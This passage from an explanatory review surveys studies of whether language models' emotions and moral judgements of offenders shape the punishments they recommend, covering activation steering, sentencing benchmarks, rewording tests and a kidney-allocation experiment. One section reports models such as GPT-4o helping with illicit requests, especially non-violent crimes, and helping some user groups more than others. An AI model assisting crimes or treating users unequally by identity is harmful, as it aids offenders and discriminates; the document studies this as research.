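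For people, this rules out the pause, the extra task and the grid as explanations. Practice is an unlikely explanation because both groups had played earlier rounds without any task. Attention could still explain the result, because a question about emotion, unlike a sum, makes someone think about what Player 1 did. Asking how many more points Player 1 had kept would have drawn attention to the unfairness without mentioning emotion.

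The study reports the arithmetic control only for people, so it is unclear whether some other question would have made the models harsher too. The models' answers were also more exposed to the wording of the prompt. A model gave its first emotion rating, its decision and its second emotion rating in a single line, so the first rating was already in the text when it produced the decision. The prompt's sample line put an unpleasant emotion before a decision to punish, and a model could have learned the connection from it. The version without emotion questions also used punishing as its sample decision, but with no emotion beside it.

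Liu and colleagues argue that their comparison shows the models did not merely inherit the link between emotion and punishment from their training texts. They conclude that the decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state instead of a fixed rule. The comparison shows that asking about emotion changed the decision. But people in novels, news reports and psychology papers who say they are angry often go on to punish someone, and a model that had just reported a negative emotion could choose punishment by imitating those texts. The researchers also say that the sharp jump at 16 to 14 fits a learned rule, "punish unfairness", which the models apply with little adjustment to circumstances. Both accounts may be partly right if the models follow the rule and reporting an emotion makes them follow it more strictly.

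The game also differs from sentencing, which limits what it can show about offenders. Player 1 has committed no crime, and the observer rates its own emotion but does not evaluate Player 1. The punishment is all or nothing, so the experiment measures whether a model punishes but not how severely. The newest model tested was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

### Inducing anger and disgust

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in models directly and tested whether these affected the models' decisions in the same ways that studies have found in humans. They used several open-weight models, mainly a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Two of their tasks involved punishment.

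The first task used short cases of negligence or wrongdoing, such as a drunk driver who injures someone or a used-car salesman who conceals a defect that later costs the customer $1,000 to repair. The model rated on a five-point scale how strongly it agreed that the person should be blamed. In response to a separate prompt, it rated how strongly it agreed that the recommended punishment should be severe.

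The second task used vignettes about cruelty, cheating and violations of purity, including one about a man who eats his dog after a car kills it. As before, the model rated in separate prompts whether the act was wrong, whether it deserved punishment, whether it was harmful, whether it had bad consequences, and whether the model would do it itself. The researchers averaged the ratings for wrongness and punishment into a condemnation score, and those for harm and consequences into a harm score.

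They induced emotions in two ways. The first, *in-context priming*, puts the emotion in the prompt:

1. The researchers write an instruction telling the model to pretend to be a person who feels, for example, anger, and add examples of how an angry person talks.
2. They set the strength with a word, such as "highly".
3. They put the instruction before the question and compare the answer with the one the model gives without it.

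The second, *representation-level steering*, leaves the prompt alone and adds a direction to the model's activations, as Wu and Shi did:

1. The researchers run texts labelled as angry or neutral through the model.
2. At a chosen layer, they record the hidden state, which is the list of numbers with which the model represents the text at that stage of its processing.
3. They fit a probe that distinguishes the angry texts from the neutral ones. This gives them a direction, *v*, that points from neutral towards angry.
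4. While the model answers a question, they add this direction to its hidden state, *h*, for each word or part of a word that it writes.

The formula for the last step is

new *h* = *h* + β × *v* / |*v*|

where |*v*| is the length of *v* and β sets the strength of the steering. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If *h* is (1, 2), *v* is (3, 4) and β is 10, then |*v*| is 5, the researchers add (6, 8), and the new hidden state is (7, 10). In the smaller Qwen3 they did this at two layers, with β between 20 and 40. The facts of the case and the model's parameters stay the same, as a test of the one-attitude view requires.

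Without any induced emotion, every family of models gave higher condemnation scores to the acts it rated as more harmful. This is weak evidence for a shared attitude, because the acts differed in seriousness. The condemnation score also averages the ratings for wrongness and punishment, so it does not show how the two are related, which matters most for coupling. A model that rates an act 5 for wrongness and 1 for punishment gets the same score, 3, as a model that rates it 3 for both. Tak and colleagues do not report how closely the two ratings were correlated.

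Inducing emotions in the models tests the view more directly. Disgust raised condemnation whether the researchers induced it by prompting or by steering, and more harmful acts still received more condemnation. Anger made Qwen3 recommend more severe punishment in the legal cases. Ai2's Olmo 3 models often responded weakly or inconsistently to the anger prompts but strongly to steering. These results fit the main prediction of the one-attitude view, since the recommended penalty changed although the facts did not.

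### Why reasoning matters

The effect of steering in the legal cases depended on whether the model reasoned before it answered. Qwen3 has a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. With thinking on, steering towards anger tended to raise both blame and recommended punishment. With thinking off, the increase shrank or disappeared in some models and reversed in others.

A likely explanation is that steering affects more text when the model reasons before answering. A model in thinking mode may write several hundred words about the case. The added direction affects each of those words, and the model then bases its rating partly on them. With thinking off, the model answers almost immediately. Tak and colleagues tested this by steering the smaller Qwen3 only while it reasoned, and not while it gave its final answer. In several tasks the result was much the same as when they steered throughout,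 which suggests that much of the effect comes through the written reasoning. However, those tasks were about money and gambling, and the researchers did not report the same test for punishment.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the one-attitude view. If anger worsened the model's evaluation of the salesman, and that evaluation directly set the penalty, the penalty should rise whether or not the model reasoned first. A defender could answer that small models form an evaluation only by writing about the case, much as someone can become indignant while telling a story that had not bothered him before. The attitude would then still produce both answers, but only in models that had been able to form it.

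### Playing a role

A prompt that tells a model to pretend to be angry may change its answer without changing its evaluation. The model could work out what an angry person would say and then say it. The written reasoning in *Sparks of Rationality* contains clear examples. In one, the smaller Qwen3 had to choose the morally better of two actions. The first would certainly save one life. The second would save five lives with a probability of 25% and three with a probability of 75%, so even its worst outcome was better. Prompted to feel fear, the model calculated that the second action would save 3.5 lives on average and noted more than once that the question was about morality, not personal fear. It then chose the first action because the prompt had told it to pretend to be afraid.

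Steering produced a different kind of reasoning. When the researchers steered the larger Qwen3 model (8 billion parameters) towards fear and asked it to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it wrote that it was shaking and that the user was making it panic. It didn't mention pretending. Tak and colleagues call the earlier pattern "thinking about emotion" and this one "emotional thinking". They acknowledge that a prompt makes the source of the emotion obvious, and suggest that future studies use less conspicuous methods, because emotions affect people's judgements more when people don't notice the source.

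Steering is therefore better evidence for the one-attitude view than prompting, but it does not rule out role-play. The researchers derived the direction for anger from texts in which people express anger, so adding it may make a model write as an angry character would, including by recommending a severe punishment.

The objection also applies to *Outraged AI*. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid telling models what to feel, and they argue that earlier experiments with prompts such as "you are angry" could not show whether a model's own emotional states guide its choices. They did not name an emotion in their prompts, but they told each model to forget that it was an AI and to be a particular human participant, and then asked for its true feelings.

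The experiments may also appear in the models' training texts. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Several of the models that Tak and colleagues tested rejected more unfair offers when the researchers induced sadness or disgust, and researchers have found the same in people. Tak and colleagues suggest that the models may show this pattern so consistently because the game is widely studied and its results appear in their training texts. *Outraged AI* adapted another classic game, so its models' training texts could have included descriptions of outraged observers who pay to punish. Researchers still dispute whether disgust reliably makes people condemn others more harshly, so a model that dependably shows this effect may also be reproducing a well-known claim about people.

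### A shift in every rating

Even if an induced emotion does change how a model evaluates things, the change may not be specific to the offender. Blame and punishment could rise together because the model has become harsher about everyone, or because it now gives higher ratings to everything. In the legal cases, more blame and more punishment both meant stronger agreement with a statement. Tak and colleagues presented the answers in both orders, from agree to disagree and the reverse, which controls for a preference for whichever option comes first but not for a tendency to agree more strongly. A statement such as "a warning would be enough" would have helped detect that tendency, because a model that condemned the salesman more should agree with it less.

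The researchers also described people in financial difficulty, such as a patient who could not afford home oxygen equipment, and asked whether public assistance should increase or decrease. Steering Qwen3 towards anger made it recommend more help, whereas angry people usually recommend less. Anger often had the same effect on other models. The researchers suggest that their direction for anger may mix anger at a person with moral outrage, or even with compassion. Outrage on behalf of victims could explain why a model would recommend both harsher punishment and more generous aid. A general push towards higher scores could also explain it, since higher scores meant both more aid and more punishment.

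Another of their tasks is closer to the case of the two burglars. A professor accuses a student of adding text to an exam after the teaching assistant has graded it, and the evidence is evenly balanced. An extra sentence makes the student seem either more suspicious, for example by saying that he is on academic probation, or more trustworthy. Anger makes people rely more on such clues, but neither anger nor sadness detectably changed how closely Qwen3's verdicts followed them. Tak and colleagues think that the model's explicit reasoning may have prevented the effect. The result provides no evidence that anger makes a model count a bad reputation more heavily against the accused, as it might if anger worked by worsening the model's view of him.

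A study of offenders could separate these possibilities by adding ratings that condemnation should not affect. If steering the model towards anger raised a burglar's danger rating and his sentence, but not the model's estimate of his height, a general shift in ratings would be a poor explanation. The study could also have the model rate both the burglar and the police officer who arrested him in the same case. Anger at the burglar should not raise the officer's danger rating.

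Results from stronger models suggest such effects may be smaller in current systems. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to short descriptions of everyday conduct, so that "buying a purebred puppy" became "feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable the conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, positive emotions raised the average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. With GPT-5.1, the changes were 0.12 and 0.24 points. Four people who rated 100 of the descriptions showed no consistent pattern, and on average their ratings rose slightly with both kinds of emotion.

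In these descriptions, the person acting felt the emotion, and Saim and Jiang did not ask about punishment. Their results still show that models can treat an emotion as evidence about someone's character. Remorse is unpleasant, but it made the models judge conduct more leniently, while relief often made them harsher, perhaps because it suggested that the person had expected to get into trouble. A sentence about remorse could therefore change how a model evaluates an offender without asking the model to feel or pretend anything. If the burglar's blame rating and sentence both fell, that would fit the one-attitude view. However, courts often treat remorse as a reason for leniency, so a model that had learned their practice would give the same answers.

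## The view that models report learned rules and typical sentences

On the rule-reporting view, learned practice could explain a model's other answers about offenders, such as those about danger or prison, as well as its response to remorse. The model has trained on a great deal of text about crime, and it gives the answers that this text makes likely.

### Words and sentences that occur together

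Pre-training text includes statutes, judgments and news reports, in which grave acts, harsh words and long sentences tend to appear together. A report about a man who beat a pensioner to death may quote the judge calling him a danger to the public, then give his life sentence in the next line. A report about a shoplifter may call him a nuisance and end with a fine. A model learns to continue reports like these. If a researcher later describes a killing and asks for a danger rating, a high number is the likely continuation. If the researcher asks for a punishment in a separate conversation, a long prison sentence is likely, so the two answers agree even though neither influenced the other.

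This could also explain why a model gives different sentences for the same offence. Judgments mention previous convictions, guilty pleas and elderly victims, and often explain how these affected the sentence, so a model can learn the usual adjustments as well as the usual sentence. The law also contains moral judgements, since legislators set higher maximum penalties for crimes they consider worse. A model could therefore reproduce the connection other people have made between condemnation and punishment without condemning anyone itself.

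If models report learned rules and typical sentences, the penalties they recommend should depend mainly on the category of offence and the country whose law applies. The models should also sometimes miss a small change in wording that reverses the meaning of an act. For example, a model that relied on familiar wording might recommend prison for a man who forced a neighbour's door to rescue her, because only one word separates his case from that of a man who forced it to rob her.

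### Agreement with courts and judges

In *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, researchers at the University of Haifa had models predict the sentences in real criminal cases. The predictions correlated strongly with the sentences the courts had imposed, and were about as severe. Repeated runs of one model gave similar results, as did different models. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the data, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, in October 2024, so the models date from that month or earlier.

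The pilot suggests that models know enough to report learned rules and typical sentences. It is less clear whether they rely on this knowledge when recommending a sentence, because asking a model to predict a court's decision already means asking for the typical sentence. If the cases ranged from minor to very serious, a table of average sentences would also have produced a strong correlation. Experiments that vary one detail of a case, such as *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), can better test whether the offender affects the recommendation.

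Another Haifa study, *AI in terrorism sentencing*, compared models' predictions with the sentences that Israeli civilian and military courts gave for attempted murder in terrorism cases. The predictions were close to the real sentences, but the models had trouble with case-specific details. One would expect this result from a model that had learned the usual sentence for an offence and adjusted it too little.

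In the pilot, the models could have seen some of the judgments in training. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which Oren Gazal of Haifa presented in May 2026, avoided this problem by using two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. The researchers compared the sentences of 123 retired judges with those of GPT, Gemini and Claude models. They tried three kinds of prompt:

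- zero-shot, which gives the model only the task
- few-shot, which adds worked examples
- chain-of-thought, which asks the model to reason before it answers

The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct one. Every model was closer to this average than the judges were.

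This benchmark gives better scores to models whose sentences are close to the judges' average. If five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, their average is 8, and they are 2.4 years away from it on average. A model that gives 7, 8 and 9 years in three runs is only two-thirds of a year away. It would score better than the judges even if it only recalled roughly what such crimes usually get. The result fits rule reporting well, but a judge with firm moral views and ordinary opinions about sentencing would also score well. Two cases are also too few to show how a model's sentences change with its view of the offender.

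Low variation also occurs outside sentencing. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models' answers tended to vary less than people's and to exaggerate the effects found in people, even where the two sets of answers correlated highly. One experiment tested how people decide what caused an event, and courts don't publish typical answers to that question. The narrow range of sentences in the Haifa study may partly reflect this general tendency.

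There is less evidence for the other part of the prediction, that penalties depend on the country. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), a small Qwen model extracted sentencing factors from 200 Chinese cases, and three legal experts and three larger models rated its output. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B agreed with the experts most closely, and GPT-4o agreed less, possibly because it had seen less Chinese legal text in pre-training. This suggests that a model's knowledge of sentencing depends on which countries' laws were in its training data. But the larger models did not recommend sentences. A more direct test would ask models to recommend a sentence for the same burglary while varying the country or the law.

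### Written rules and usual practice

A model could report what the law says or what judges usually do, and these sometimes differ. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetically the case portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges had shown the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

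A later experiment tested GPT-5 on which state's law applies to a traffic accident. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech magazine article, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, whereas 61 federal judges had done so in 52% of cases. GPT-4.1 was correct in only 50%, so not all models follow rules strictly. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party in this experiment.

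In both experiments, the models that followed the law most closely were not reproducing what judges did. Posner offers an explanation in a 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Models train on the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. If a judge rules for a defendant partly out of pity, the opinion will probably cite a precedent. Sentencing may be different, because a judgment also records the length of the sentence. If pity took six months off, the model learns from the shorter sentence, even if the judge never mentions pity.

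Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, provide further evidence that models distinguish the law from what judges do. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models followed the rules much more rigidly than people did, but were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision than when asked to decide themselves. A model that could only repeat typical outcomes should have given the same answer to both questions. The result is easier to explain if the models had learned both the rules and something about how judges depart from them, and used whichever the prompt called for.

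None of these experiments involved choosing a prison sentence. An appeal has a limited set of outcomes, and a precedent may settle it, but a burglary statute may allow anything from a fine to ten years in prison. A model that follows rules strictly still has to choose a sentence within that range, and its view of the burglar could affect the choice.

### Small changes of meaning

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' moral ratings change when a few changed words alter the morality of an act. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the correlation was so high because the model's training text contained many sentences similar to those it rated. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and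 the researchers argued that models would be expected to generalise to similar sequences of tokens, whether or not the meaning is similar.

They took 30 of the original scenarios and reworded each one so that most of the words stayed the same but the meaning changed. In one pair, someone cuts off an elder's beard to "shame" him or to "shave" him. A group of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The researchers put both versions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-70B and CENTAUR, a version of the same Llama model that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. They asked each question ten times. Some of the average ratings were:

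| Act (original / reworded) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Executing / laying off surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 / 0.04 | −4.00 / −3.61 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

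People approved of a campaign to free the wrongfully convicted and on average disapproved of one to free the rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini rated both as almost perfectly ethical, and the other models also rated the two similarly. The example is relevant to offenders because changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" makes the prisoners guilty instead of innocent. GPT-4o-mini's ratings did change when cats were replaced with rats, though less than people's did.

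Across all 30 pairs, rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded acts was 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.54 for people. It was 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for CENTAUR, neither of which differed significantly from the human correlation after correction for multiple tests. All four models had agreed almost perfectly with people about the original acts, so the usual test would have missed this weakness.

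The results fit rule reporting, but the models only judged acts and did not recommend punishments, which the view also has to explain. If a model missed the change from "rob" to "rescue" both when rating danger and when recommending a sentence, its two answers would still agree, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that one attitude lay behind both. Some of the reworded acts are also so odd that a model might have treated the new word as a mistake, although the instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not an error.

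Stronger models seem to miss fewer such changes. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) made small edits to short descriptions of everyday conduct. Half of the edits reversed the correct moral verdict and half left it unchanged. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model with 11 kinds of prompt. Under the prompts that held up best for each model, accuracy mostly fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points after the edits. A model that was right about 95% of the originals but ignored every edit would have been right about only half of the edited versions, a fall of around 45 points. Picking the best prompts makes the models look better, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

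Models also respond to changes that matter morally but do not settle the answer. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They made the good consequences explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers with the model's supposed family. These changes typically made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke a moral rule. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept to the rules more and changed their answers less, as one might expect if companies' training was making models more rule-bound. But even these models did not simply apply a rule such as "do not kill" in every version.

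Morally irrelevant wording can change a model's judgement. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed emotional but irrelevant text before moral questions and found that it could shift models' judgements by more than 30%. Applying a rule about the act would not produce such a shift, but relying on learned associations between emotional language and moral verdicts might. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a related result by Kilov and colleagues. GPT-4o outscored non-expert people on most measures of moral competence on published ethical vignettes, but models did less well on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among other details and avoided morally loaded words.

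*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that trivial changes to the text had comparatively little effect on the verdicts of four models. Changing the point of view had a large effect, and changing how the researchers asked for the verdict reversed the most verdicts. Similar wording is therefore only part of the explanation for models' mistakes. Vignettes about offenders are best written in plain language, since a model may sentence a burglar described as "a menace who preyed on a terrified widow" more harshly than one who "entered an occupied dwelling" because of the wording.

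### Refusals and the length of sentences

*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to requests for help with crime. The researchers used a language model to turn the facts of Chinese and US court cases into first-person accounts, then added requests such as for help preparing tools for the crime or inventing a defence. This produced 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence. The researchers counted a response as safe if it gave no help with the crime. GPT-4o's responses were safe about 57% of the time under both countries' law.

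For the Chinese cases, Wang and colleagues also recorded the prison sentence the court imposed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were more likely to help with crimes that had received shorter sentences. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for the US cases, but in both countries the models they tested were more likely to help with non-violent crimes than with violent ones. For GPT-4o, the difference was about 13 percentage points in China and 8 in the US. Models were especially likely to help with offences such as illegal gambling, smuggling and disorderly conduct.

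Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the training text. News reports and encyclopedias cover violent and sensational crimes more than the minor offences that make up most court cases, so models may learn to treat only the former as serious. This is close to the co-occurrence explanation. A model trained on many alarming accounts of murder and few of illegal gambling could refuse to help with murder without weighing the harm of either.

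However, almost any account of models would predict the same pattern. Someone who cared about victims would be more likely to refuse to help with a murder than with a card game, and so would a model trained specifically to refuse violent requests. Longer sentences also go with greater harm, more violence and more publicity, and the comparison does not separate these factors. Refusing a request is also different from judging a person or recommending a penalty, since a model might refuse to help a burglar and still recommend a short sentence for him.

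Some of the results fit poorly with the view that models report learned rules. GPT-4o correctly identified the kind of legal risk in only 7% of its responses to the Chinese requests and 15% of those to the US requests. A model may have learned a law without mentioning it, but these figures provide little evidence that GPT-4o applied criminal law before helping or refusing.

The user's identity also affected whether models helped when the request was otherwise the same. In the US cases, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini were about 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to help users who said they were not white. A rule about the offence cannot explain this. General harshness towards people the model views negatively cannot explain the effect of identity either, at least in DeepSeek-R1. That model gave more help to members of groups that its written reasoning portrayed as less warm or less competent.

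### Judges follow tariffs too

Even if a model's recommended sentences matched the courts' perfectly, it might still have values. Human judges generally follow *tariffs*, the usual ranges of sentences for different offences, but they also have moral opinions about the people they sentence. A judge who finds a burglar contemptible may still give him the usual three years because she thinks fairness requires similar sentences for similar cases, so her consistency is no evidence that she lacks a conscience.

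The law students in Posner and Saran's comparison followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as GPT-4o did, but this doesn't show that they had no moral views about war crimes. They may have thought that a judge ought to set such views aside, or that the exercise required it. Katz and Zamir's models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law. When instructed to decide on the basis of justice, they disregarded the legal rules, whereas people balanced the two. Rule-following under the first instruction therefore doesn't show that a model has only rules to draw on.

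A defender of rule reporting can answer that the training text is also full of opinions about justice, so a model could have learned what people usually call fair just as it learned what sentences burglars usually get. This is reasonable, but people learn most of their moral opinions from others too. The answer also makes the view harder to test, because if every answer a model gives counts as a report of something in the training text, none could count against the view. A better test would be a case that the text does not cover, such as an invented offence with no usual penalty.

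The comparison with judges also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend coupling. If a judge gives a contemptible burglar and a likeable one the same three-year sentence, she still has values, but her opinion of each man made no difference to his punishment.

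## The view that models judge people but keep the judgement out of the consequence

People other than judges also keep their opinion of someone out of a decision about him. A surgeon may blame a drunk driver entirely for a crash and still operate on him before his victim, because the driver's injuries are worse. An examiner may dislike a student and still mark her paper like everyone else's. Both think it would be unfair to act on their judgement of the person.

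A language model might work in the same way. It could evaluate the volatile burglar unfavourably and rate him as highly dangerous, yet still recommend the same sentence for him as for the quiet one, because it treats their reputations as an improper reason to punish them differently. Unlike a model that only reports rules, it would form an evaluation of him and then leave it out of the sentence it recommends.

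A low correlation between ratings and sentences would not be enough to confirm this view. If a model keeps its judgement out of the sentence on principle, it should also describe the use of that judgement as unfair when asked, and its sentences should still vary with the reasons it classes as proper. The best evidence for such a pattern comes from medicine.

### Two patients and one kidney

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta vignettes about two patients who need the same treatment. They ran seven of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations, and compared the answers with people's answers from an earlier study of kidney transplants.

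Patients A and B are alike except that B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, any of which can damage the kidneys. Only one kidney is available, and the patient who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. In the first experiment, the model reads that A received the kidney because of B's habit. It then rates B's responsibility for the habit, the illness and the denial of treatment, in that order, from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes).

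| Is B responsible for… | People | All models | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the habit? | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the kidney failure? | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not getting the transplant? | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Models and people agreed almost exactly about the habit. Models that reasoned first also matched people on the other two questions, while those that did not reason gave lower ratings.

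In half the vignettes, B gave up the habit after the diagnosis. This lowered the models' ratings of his responsibility for missing the transplant by 0.89 points and people's by 0.79, but barely changed either group's ratings of his responsibility for the habit. The models' judgements therefore depended on more than whether B had smoked.

### Who should get the kidney

In the second experiment, the models had to give the kidney to A, give it to B or choose at random. In every case, B had given up the habit and his doctor expected him to do as well after a transplant as A would, so the two differed only in B's past.

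People chose A 67.6% of the time and B 3.2% of the time, and otherwise decided randomly. Models chose A in 9.4% of their answers with reasoning and 24.7% of those without. Across all 19 configurations, they decided randomly 82.6% of the time.

The vignettes also varied what the patients had known. In some they knew that the habit could damage their kidneys, in others they didn't know but could easily have found out, and in the rest they had no easy way to find out. After choosing, the models rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

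| Statement | People, average | Models, average | Models, when B knew the risk | Models, when B had no easy way to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by B's habit would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.61 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| B was responsible for the habit | 5.95 | 5.38 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| B was responsible for his kidney failure | 5.17 | 3.89 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| If A gets the kidney because of B's habit, that is B's own fault | 4.84 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

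On average, models held B less responsible than people did, but most of that difference came from the vignettes in which B was ignorant of the risk, so it may not explain the models' reluctance to favour A. People's ratings hardly changed with what B had known, whereas the models' ratings fell steeply when he had no easy way to find out about the risk. They fell about as far when a person or an AI system had wrongly told him that the habit was safe.

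The vignettes in which B knew the risk are therefore the fairest test. In these, the models held him at least as responsible for his habit as people did, and about as responsible for his kidney failure. Yet they gave A the kidney only 24.2% of the time, compared with about 71% for people. Hosseini and colleagues call this difference between judging responsibility and acting on it the *judgment-consequence gap*.

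Despite the gap, the models' decisions were somewhat related to their judgements. The models rarely favoured A, and when B had no easy way to know the risk, the share of answers favouring A fell further, from 24.2% to 7.5%. Among people, the share fell by fewer percentage points, from about 71% to 62%.

Much of this change must have come from a minority of models. Of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, five chose A in no more than 5% of their answers either way. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, chose A almost every time and never decided randomly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but gave the kidney to B about a fifth of the time. A study of sentencing would need to report each model separately, because an average across such different models may not describe any of them.

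### Fault and responsibility

Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that models tend not to apply the word "fault". In the first experiment they asked whether B was *responsible* for missing the transplant, and in the second whether it was his own *fault*. Models rated his fault far lower than people did. The researchers connect this to a distinction in the psychology of blame. On their reading, models readily judge that someone caused an outcome but less readily hold it against him.

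However, the second experiment also used a longer scale and included patients who had not known the risk, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the word. Comparing similar cases gives a different result. Models rated responsibility for missing the transplant at 2.92 on the five-point scale for patients who had given up the habit, and fault at 3.82 on the seven-point scale for patients who had given it up and had known the risk. Both ratings are just below the midpoint. The change of word may have made little difference to the models, but people's answers shifted from slightly above the midpoint for responsibility to well above it for fault.

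How large the gap looks therefore depends on which question is taken as the judgement. In the human study, access to information about the risk affected who got the kidney, and a mediation analysis attributed almost all of that effect to people's ratings of fault. If fault is the judgement that matters for the decision, the models' low fault ratings fit their random choices fairly well, and the models had less of a judgement to keep out of those choices. In a study of offenders, a model might likewise agree that a burglar was responsible for the burglary without blaming him much, so the researcher should ask about both responsibility and blame.

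### Refusing to act on a judgement

The models' ratings of unfairness are the most direct evidence that they withheld a judgement on principle. The models rated it unfair to decide by B's habit, whereas people's ratings were close to neutral.

Reasoning led the models to rate B as more responsible, but they also chose at random more often. In the seven models tested with and without reasoning, it raised ratings of B's responsibility for his kidney failure by 0.36 points and for missing the transplant by 0.56, which brought them closer to people's ratings. The share of random choices rose from 81.5% to 88.0%. Most of that increase came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose A in 32.8% of its answers without reasoning and 1.7% with it, and GPT-5.4-mini chose A in 58.9% without and 46.1% with. If the models had randomised only because they answered too quickly to connect the two questions, reasoning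 should have made them favour A more often.

Hosseini and colleagues then examined the reasons that five of the models gave for 450 decisions. In 279 of these, the model had rated B highly responsible and still decided randomly. In 97% of those cases, its text acknowledged B's responsibility and then cited fairness or equal treatment as a reason to set it aside. The researchers classified the texts by searching for keywords, which they call a coarse method. The texts from the two OpenAI models were explanations written for the reader, because the company does not release the models' private reasoning. Such explanations may justify a choice that the model made for another reason.

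Reluctance to choose could be one such reason. Five models had picked the third option, "decide randomly", in 79.3% of their answers. When the researchers relabelled it, the models picked "flip a coin" 73.5% of the time and "leave it to chance" 77.8%, but "decline to choose" only 59.1%. The drop for "decline to choose" suggests that the models valued giving the patients equal chances. They still picked it in most answers, though, even though it gave neither patient anything, so some of the apparent fairness may have been reluctance to choose.

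The format of the experiment also enlarged the gap. Each conversation had taken the model through many versions of the vignette. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, deciding randomly was still the most common answer, but it fell from 83% to 64%, and A and B each became more common.

Earlier research had found a gap between models' stated values and their moral judgements that no principle seemed to explain. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues called this gap hypocrisy. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 how much they valued things such as fairness and loyalty, then had them rate the wrongness of 68 acts, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. People who say they value fairness tend to condemn cheating more, and people's stated values explain between 17% and 38% of the variation in their judgements.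 For GPT-4 the figure was below 6%, and for Claude about 10% at most. The values that did predict a model's judgements usually didn't match the kind of act being judged. Claude's concern for purity, for instance, predicted how it judged every kind of act.

However, Nunes and colleagues treated each run of a model as a separate participant. Different people hold different values, but a hundred runs of GPT-4 may differ mainly in how harshly they happen to use the scale. In that case, a weak correlation is poor evidence of whether GPT-4's values guide its judgements. A study of how judgement relates to punishment can avoid this problem by comparing a model's answers about different offenders, rather than repeated answers about the same one.

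### Blame and risk

Hosseini and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other treatments: a costly drug that could extend a lung cancer patient's life by up to ten weeks, and a hip replacement for osteoarthritis. B's habit was smoking in both. In the hip vignettes, smoking had not caused the illness but made infection and poor healing after surgery more likely. These versions had no human answers for comparison.

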